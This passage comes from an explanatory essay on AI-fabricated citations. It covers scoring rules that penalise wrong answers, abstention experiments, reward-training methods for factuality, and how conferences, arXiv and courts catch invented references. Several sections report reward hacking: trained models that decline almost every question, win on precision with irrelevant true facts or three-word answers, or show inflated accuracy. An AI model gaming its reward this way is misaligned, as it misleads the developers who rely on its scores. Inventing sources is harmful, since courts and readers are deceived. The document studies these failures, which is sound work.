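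References don't fit this explanation well. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues note that authors publicise their work, so most publications should appear several times, yet models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

### Stating the penalty in the question

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to put the scoring rule in the prompt. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This is the same trade-off as in the calculation above, with a threshold of 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

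For the *Nature* version, they tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, compares the two answers, and abstains if they disagree. They ran four models on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, with and without the safeguard:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with safeguard | Score with stated penalty of 1 | The same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
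| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for every model, but would adopt it for every model if errors were penalised. Applying the penalty matters more here than telling the model about it. When the researchers applied the same penalty without telling GPT-5, the safeguard still raised its score from 0.05 to 0.28. Announcing the penalty mainly helped GPT-5 without the safeguard, raising its score from 0.05 to 0.18.

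At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

The main objection to such a model is that people don't want it. According to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users would quickly get frustrated if ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time. He adds that the changes could greatly increase costs, so companies have little reason to make them.

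Kalai and colleagues' proposal partly addresses this objection because it doesn't fix one level of caution. The same model can guess when the prompt sets no penalty for errors and abstain when the penalty is high. But they acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a developer still has to choose how cautious the model should be by default. The objection also seems weaker for citations than for answers in general, because a model can leave out only the source and still answer the question.

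OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. That is true, but it doesn't show that a model can abstain reliably and still be useful.

### Abstaining for the wrong reason

A model that abstains more after reading such a rule isn't necessarily following it. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this by asking twelve versions of small open models short factual questions. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

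The models' decisions on individual questions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a low threshold shouldn't answer it at a higher one, unless its confidence has changed. In the worst case, a model broke this rule on 40% of questions.

One possible explanation is that the models didn't know how likely they were to be right. To test this, Moon told them the probability that a proposed answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037, so they mostly failed to apply the rule even when given that probability. Larger models may do better, since the four in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more at higher thresholds.

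These results suggest caution about any prompt that makes a model cite less. Naboulsi's prompt, which permitted uncertainty, more than halved the share of answers with citations, but some of the models may have been reacting to the wording rather than to doubts about particular sources. To find out, a tester could check whether most of the citations that disappeared would have been invented.

Training can reward abstention directly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* found that *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026)

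A moderate reward for saying "I don't know" reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

The size of that reward can affect how often a model declines. KnowRL, a training method that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, an attempt scores 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. On hard questions, *p* is almost always below that. In four of their training runs, the model ended up declining at least 97% of the time. A fifth run, which followed the published recipe more closely, stayed near 0.2%, so the reward doesn't always have this effect.

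An accuracy score that leaves out declined questions can rise even when a model gives fewer correct answers. The released KnowRL model declined 93.0% of 500 SimpleQA questions, compared with 10.2% for the model it was trained from. Its correct answers fell from nine to two, but its reported accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7%.

### Accurate facts that don't answer the question

A model can also keep answering but choose facts that are easy to get right. Chen and colleagues measured this by training Llama 3.1 8B with several rewards. A program split each answer into factual claims and searched the web for evidence. If *F* of the *T* claims had support, the model earned *F*/(*T* + 1), which is close to the answer's precision. Some versions added a reward for detail, based on the number of supported claims, or a reward for relevance, which the model earned if a judge preferred its answer to the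 original model's. They then had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported facts per answer | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
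| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the judge preferred the original model's answers more than half the time. Adding a reward for detail improved both precision and detail, but the judge chose the new answers even less often because the model had added true, general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance lowered precision by less than two points, and the judge then preferred the trained model's answers more than half the time.

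The number of supported facts in the table went up under the precision reward, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward can produce very short answers, since a single safe fact has perfect precision. The "+ 1" in the formula may partly explain the increase, because one supported claim alone earns 1/2, while 50 supported claims earn 50/51.

Rewarding a model for the share of its citations that exist could have similar side effects. The safest strategy would be to cite a few famous papers that the model remembers perfectly, whatever the question. These citations would be real and correct in every detail, but most would be irrelevant to the question. Rewarding relevance might prevent this, but it depends on a judge that can tell whether a source is appropriate. Chen and colleagues' results also come entirely from automatic judges.

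### What the rewards credited

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce five methods for making models more factual, including Chen and colleagues' and KnowRL. They could not fully reproduce any of the published results. When they trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each method, none substantially improved its performance on four tests compared with the untrained model.

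They looked at what each reward was paying for:

- Off-topic facts. The reward from Chen and colleagues' method rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, and 36% of that model's biographies contained such claims.
- Length. On open questions, KnowRL's model wrote longer answers with more unsupported claims. Its precision on biographies was 28.1%, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model.
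- Format. The reward from Chen and colleagues' method ranked its own model's answers above the others only because the others failed its format check.
- Brevity. A method called FAITH cut the average biography from 274 words to 3. It had the highest precision of all on biographies, 37.4%, with fewer than one supported fact per answer.

The reward clearly gives credit for irrelevant facts, but the evidence that training produced more of them is weaker than it looks, because the untrained model wrote them too. On biographies, removing irrelevant facts took away about 12% of the untrained model's supported facts and 11% of the trained model's. On more general questions, the shares were 20% and 25%. Amatya and colleagues also trained for only about a tenth as many steps as Chen and colleagues did, so their failure to find the published gains doesn't refute those gains.

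FAITH's three-word biographies probably come less from its reward than from an earlier training stage, in which the model was trained to imitate short answers to quiz questions. Its answers were already that short before training with the reward began. A score that counts only precision would still have ranked this model first.

### Credit for a less specific answer

Most of the scores above count an answer as right, wrong or missing, with no category for one that is correct but less specific. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, 2024) proposed also scoring answers by their level of detail. For example, "August 4, 1961" and "1961" are both correct answers when a model is asked for Barack Obama's date of birth. The method, GRANOLA QA, gives each question a list of correct answers from specific to general, then measures whether the model's answer is correct and how informative it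 is.

Yona also tested a way of matching an answer's level of detail to the model's uncertainty. It combines several of the model's responses into one, so three responses that name different days in 1961 might become "1961". When scoring accepted these more general answers, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on average, and by more for little-known subjects. Ordinary scoring had often given the model no credit for what it could answer correctly in less detail.

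Kalai and colleagues described a similar idea in 2025, which they called behavioural calibration. A behaviourally calibrated model gives the most useful answer in which it is at least *t* confident, even if that answer is less specific. Their example of a bluff is answering "September 30" when the model could honestly have said "sometime in autumn".

A developer could score citations in the same way. Between a full reference and no source there are answers such as "a 2023 paper in *Scientific Reports*", which a person can still use to find the paper. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a correct full reference is worth 1, the correct year and journal 0.4, and a correct "several studies suggest" 0.1. The model thinks it has a 40% chance of getting the full reference right, 80% for the year and journal, and 98% for the vague statement. Its average scores depend on the penalty for being wrong:

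| Answer | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reference | 0.40 | −0.20 | −1.40 |
| Year and journal | 0.32 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| "Several studies suggest" | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| "I do not remember the source" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best answer becomes less specific as the penalty rises. With no penalty, the model should guess the full reference. With a penalty of 1, it should give the year and journal, and with a penalty of 3, it should say only that several studies suggest the claim.

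This scoring also makes it less important to know why a model is being vague. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong reference, a model that is 95% sure of the full reference would score 0.90 on average by giving it, and at most 0.1 by writing "several studies" instead. Being vague would lower that model's score by at least 0.8, but it wouldn't lower the score of a model that can't name the source.

This scoring requires a checker that can handle partial descriptions, which are harder to look up than full references. A search for "a 2023 paper in *Scientific Reports*" returns thousands of papers, so the checker has to find one that supports the claim. "Several studies suggest" is even harder to check, because the checker has to confirm that several such studies exist. If the checker always accepts the phrase, the model can get the 0.1 for any claim.

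## Why people and outside bodies make the final check, and how well they do it

Lookup programs leave some citations undecided and flag some good ones by mistake, so conferences, archives and courts let people make the final decision. Better tools could remove some of the reasons for relying on people, and people also miss a great deal.

### Sources that a program can't open

A person with a library subscription can read paywalled papers that a checking program usually can't. This access matters little for checking that a paper exists, because publishers register titles and authors in open indexes, but checking whether the paper supports a claim requires its text.

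People can't access some sources either. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe one such case in *GhostCite*, a reference to a 2018 paper on hardware security. Google Scholar lists the paper because other papers cite it, but they couldn't find the paper itself, and the cited volume and page numbers don't match the journal's records. They suspect that such references sometimes point to internal or restricted documents. They still counted this one as a "ghost citation", although "unverifiable" would have been a safer verdict.

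American case law has a similar gap. Most decisions come from state trial courts and never reach the commercial databases Westlaw and Lexis, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out. A real decision may therefore be missing from both, and someone may have to ask the court for it.

These access problems are shrinking. Publishers could let checking programs read their papers, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for comparing legal citations with court records.

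### Accusing a named author

A flag on a chatbot's answer takes the reader a few minutes to check, but a flag on a submitted paper can keep it from being published. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million citations in conference papers, and the researchers could confirm only 739 of those as invalid. The program wrongly flagged fewer than one in a thousand valid citations, but invalid citations were so rare that about 70% of its flags were still wrong.

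Even a correct flag doesn't show who made the mistake. Sixteen of the papers cite a well-known method, AugMix, under a title it never had. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in the "cite" button on OpenReview, the site where many AI conferences handle submissions, so the authors may have trusted an official source. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that one non-existent reference in a NeurIPS paper also appeared in an early version of someone else's paper. A language model may have learned it there, or a person may have copied it. Xu and colleagues also found a non-existent reference in a paper for a security conference held in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

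As checkers improve, fewer good references will need a person to clear them. But an accused author should have a chance to explain, and someone will still have to decide whether the explanation is believable.

### Deciding what counts as a bad citation

Organisations also define bad citations differently. ICLR (2026), the AI conference, looked for references to documents that don't exist and for "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information". A letter in *The Lancet* about biomedical papers, quoted in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, defined bad citations more narrowly, as references whose titles match no existing publication.

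One reference in Ansari's collection gives the title of a real paper on testing how language models reason, but it leaves out two of the paper's authors, adds someone who didn't write it, and names the wrong conference. GPTZero, the company that found the reference, counted it as hallucinated, but it isn't fabricated by the *Lancet* definition because the title is real.

People have to choose the definition, because the choice depends on what the check is for. But they only have to choose it once, and a program can then apply it to every reference. If the definition includes a word like "egregiously", though, someone has to judge each case.

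### Judging relevance

Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing, probably written by a chatbot, that a judge in Washington state received. The filing cited the law accurately and described correctly what it stood for, but none of that law was relevant to the case. It would have passed checks for existence, metadata and support, but seeing the problem required understanding the dispute.

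The difficulty of judging citations is a stronger reason for human review than paywalls are. Automatic checkers still disagree about which citations fail to support their claims, and relevance is harder to judge than support. Models may get better at judging relevance, but researchers would have to compare their verdicts with those of experts before anyone could rely on them. Human reviewers also need to know the field, since someone from another field may not know which study a specialist would cite.

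### Answering for the result

Courts and conferences want a person to be responsible for each citation. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) requires authors to confirm manually that every source exists and is relevant. American lawyers are responsible for whatever they sign, even if a legal research tool supplied the citation, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a change to one state's court rules under which anyone submitting a filing must verify that the authorities it cites exist and are cited accurately.

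The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a lawyer left the final check to a program. A law clerk had caught fabricated quotes in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct them, and filed the result without reading it. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. then found seven quotes that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented. He fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

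Even with better tools, a person will have to be responsible for the citations, because a court can't fine or suspend a program. But that person doesn't have to do the checking, since a lawyer can have a program look up every case and still be responsible for any it gets wrong.

### Screening by ICLR and ACL

ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference, far too many for anyone to check every reference by hand. The organisers describe this procedure:

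1. A program extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs, who oversee the reviews of a group of papers, examined the references it had flagged.
3. The program chairs, who run the whole selection, then checked every flagged reference themselves. At least three people reviewed each paper with a flag.
4. They desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference, which means that they turned it down whatever the reviewers thought of it.
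5. Authors could appeal if they thought that this was a mistake.

ICLR says the program had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers with non-English titles because the authors had translated them into English. A person can often find the original in a few minutes. ICLR doesn't give the rate, and its total of 779 desk rejections doesn't show how often the flags were right, because it includes papers that broke other rules.

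ACL ran its screening program later, on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. By then, reviewers had already noticed many non-existent references, and the organisers had desk-rejected the papers containing them. Experts checked the program's flags by hand and confirmed that more than 100 accepted papers cited literature that doesn't exist. ACL rejected them all, although some authors may already have booked travel. It has since updated its statement to say that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

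Both procedures test for sources that don't exist or that the reference describes very badly. The misattributed example citation would pass both, because the program wouldn't flag it and the later checkers would have no reason to open the paper.

### arXiv's one-year ban

In 2026, arXiv announced that authors who submit unchecked output from a language model risk a year's suspension. The penalty requires what arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation" (CERN Courier, 2026). Such evidence can include non-existent references or comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to The Next Web, a section chair has to confirm the penalty, and authors can appeal.

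A leftover instruction to fill in the numbers is stronger evidence than a non-existent reference, because it shows that nobody read that part of the paper properly. A non-existent reference may come from a chatbot, but it may also have been copied from another paper's reference list, so a single one isn't conclusive.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. A heavy penalty can deter authors even if arXiv checks few papers, but only if they believe that someone might check theirs. Random spot checks can similarly discourage a model from inventing sources.

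### Judges and opposing lawyers

Courts have an advantage over conferences because the opposing side usually wants to find mistakes. In an Australian immigration case in December 2025, the government told the court that several authorities in the applicant's submissions did not exist. The applicant's counsel then admitted that an AI program had generated the submissions and that the solicitors had not verified the cases.

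This example comes from a public database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept since 2023. According to Vaquill, it listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. The number involving American lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a separate tracker in Britain reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October.

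Charlotin's count of 2,184 includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and some of these ended with a warning rather than a punishment. The real number of such filings must be higher. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that courts probably miss many hallucinations, that many of those they notice don't appear in a written decision, and that most state trial decisions are hard to find. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations, so the database can't show what share of the bad ones courts catch. Some of the increase may come from judges and lawyers looking harder.

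The database does show that courts check more than whether a case exists. It has separate categories for fabricated cases, false quotes, misrepresented cases and cases that a later court has overturned. One Connecticut filing from December 2025 had two fabricated cases, two false quotes, seven misrepresented cases and one overturned case. A lookup by case name would have missed most of these errors. Opposing lawyers and judges find such errors because they read the decisions.

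That reading takes time, which the party who files the documents doesn't have to spend. The Washington judge told Law360 that someone without a lawyer "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". If neither side has a lawyer, the court may have to check all the citations itself.

Judges make the same mistakes. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge. The judge's temporary order against a state law on teaching had cited a non-existent decision and quoted invented passages of the law. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes this case and another in which an Oklahoma judge admitted using ChatGPT to research an order that cited two non-existent cases.

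### Fabricated references that got through

Several audits in 2026 looked for bad references that had passed some kind of human review. Ansari studied those that GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025. Xu and colleagues covered eight conferences on AI and computer security. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues wrote the *Lancet* letter on biomedical papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references from four archives. Three of those archives hold papers that may not have been peer reviewed.

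| Material | Papers | Result | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 accepted papers | 100 references in 53 papers | flags that GPTZero's staff confirmed |
| Eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 739 references in 604 papers | flags that the researchers confirmed |
| Biomedical papers, 2023 to February 2026 | nearly 2.5 million | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers | references that a program found in no database |
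| Four archives, 2020–2025 | 2.5 million | 146,932 references in 2025 alone | an estimated excess over earlier years |

Three to five reviewers had read each of the NeurIPS papers, but some of the references they missed were easy to spot. Two contained placeholders, and one of those listed its authors as "Firstname Lastname and Others", which a simple format rule would have flagged. Ansari classed 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

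Ansari also reports that each of the 100 citations combined at least two kinds of failure, and treats this as a main reason reviewers missed them. But the procedure gave every citation a primary and a secondary category, which made that result almost inevitable. One person did all the classifying, and the data come from a company that sells a citation checker.

GPTZero also scanned 300 submissions to ICLR 2026 and listed 50 with a hallucinated reference that its staff had confirmed. Reviewers had given some of these an average rating of 8 out of 10. The 300 papers probably weren't typical, because the same rate across all 20,000 submissions would mean more than 3,000 such papers, and GPTZero expected to find hundreds.

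The problem is growing elsewhere too. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with hallucinated references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. Invalid citations aren't new, but in Xu and colleagues' collection the share of papers with one rose from an average of 0.89% between 2020 and 2024 to 1.61% in 2025.

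### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz and colleagues found a much steeper rise. Retraction Watch reports that one biomedical paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz said that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fake.

These rates may be too low. The researchers started with 126 million references but could check only 97.1 million, according to CIDRAP. Practical Neurology notes that they estimated how many of their flags were right, but not how many fabricated references they had missed.

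Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the 2,810 papers flagged in the audit remain in the literature without correction, which means publishers had acted on only about 45. "Most people assume someone is checking," he said. Many publishers may not have known about the problem until the audit, so the figure doesn't show that they looked at the other papers and decided to leave them alone.

### An excess over a baseline

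The largest number in the table, 146,932, was calculated differently from the others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched for each reference's title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, but the share of references that failed stayed fairly steady until late 2022. The researchers used that share as a baseline and attributed the later rise to language models.

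Suppose, with made-up figures, that 1% of references had no match before ChatGPT and 1.4% have none now. Out of a million references, 14,000 would have no match instead of the expected 10,000, so the estimate would be 4,000 hallucinated references. But nobody could say which of the 14,000 they were. The figure of 146,932 is the same kind of estimate, so it doesn't give publishers a list of confirmed cases to correct.

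The estimate also relies on some extrapolation. The monthly figures run to August 2025, and for the total, the researchers assumed that the trend continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August figure, but they checked only a 10% sample of its papers.

The method would overcount hallucinated references if something other than hallucination had made references harder to match after 2022, such as more citations of reports that the databases don't cover. But hallucination rates were higher in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI writing, which supports the researchers' explanation. The method checks only titles, so it misses real titles with invented authors. The researchers think the true number is probably higher than their estimate.

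### How often do reviewers miss them?

These totals don't show what share of fabricated references reviewers miss, because audits of accepted papers count only the ones they missed. ACL's reviewers caught many bad references, for example, but a paper they stopped would never appear in such an audit.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring this. They checked the published journal versions of 2,241 preprints from bioRxiv, a biology archive, that had contained unmatched references. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there, so reviewers, editors and the authors themselves removed only about one in seven before publication. The sample leaves out preprints that journals rejected, perhaps in some cases because of their references, so reviewers may do better than that overall.

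They also estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in arXiv submissions got past its moderators. That was before the ban, and the moderators' job wasn't to audit reference lists.

One reason for these results is that many reviewers don't check references thoroughly. In a survey of researchers by Xu and colleagues, 23 of the 30 who answered as reviewers (76.7%) said they don't. Even if those 30 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. Most of the reviewers (80%) also said they had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Reviewers may be leaving the job to authors, whom 91.5% of all respondents held mainly responsible for accurate citations. But 41.5% of the authors surveyed said they copy reference data without checking it.

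The survey measures what people say they do, so it can't show how well a reviewer would perform if asked to check every reference.

### Should people check everything, or only what lookup leaves open?

Researchers treat careful human checking as the standard for judging other methods when they grade a checker against labels that people assigned, and conferences do the same when they let people overrule a program. The opposing view is that people fail at this without help, so programs should check every reference first and leave people only what the programs can't settle. Ansari wants conferences to require automatic verification at submission, and Topaz and colleagues recommend something similar for journals. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 70.2% of respondents strongly supported automatic checks.

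The evidence for these views comes from two different kinds of checking. Someone who searches several databases, goes through the journal's contents and reads the paper can settle cases that a program can't, but a peer reviewer who reads only the reference list is in much the same position as a language model working from memory. Ansari suggests that busy reviewers check whether the title suits the subject, the link works and the names are familiar, all of which can be true of an invented reference.

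Human checking is therefore a good standard when people look up and read the sources, but it is slow. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to examine 2,530 flagged citations, or about 158 each. At that pace, one person would need more than a thousand years to check all 2.2 million by hand. Most references are easier to find than the flagged ones, but checking them all would still be impossible without a program to narrow down the list.

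People can also be misled by the records they search. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that seem to exist only because other papers cite them. Their program accepts a title if it finds consistent signs that several papers have cited it, so it would accept an invented title that enough papers cite. A person who stops at the search results could make the same mistake, so the final check on a doubtful source should include looking at the document itself.

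The second view is better for checking whether a source exists. But it has a serious gap, because misattributed citations pass a lookup. If people see only the citations that the lookup can't settle, nobody will check the misattributed ones against their sources. A support checker can catch some of these, but its verdicts also need testing.

Human reviewers should therefore also check some of the citations that the programs have passed. They should start with those the main argument depends on, since errors there do the most damage. Reviewers who know the subject can also judge whether these citations are appropriate. A random sample would then show how much the programs are missing. If a reviewer reads the sources for 300 randomly chosen citations and finds nothing wrong, the share of bad citations among those passed is probably below 1%. If 1% were bad, a sample of that size would include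 at least one of them about 95% of the time.
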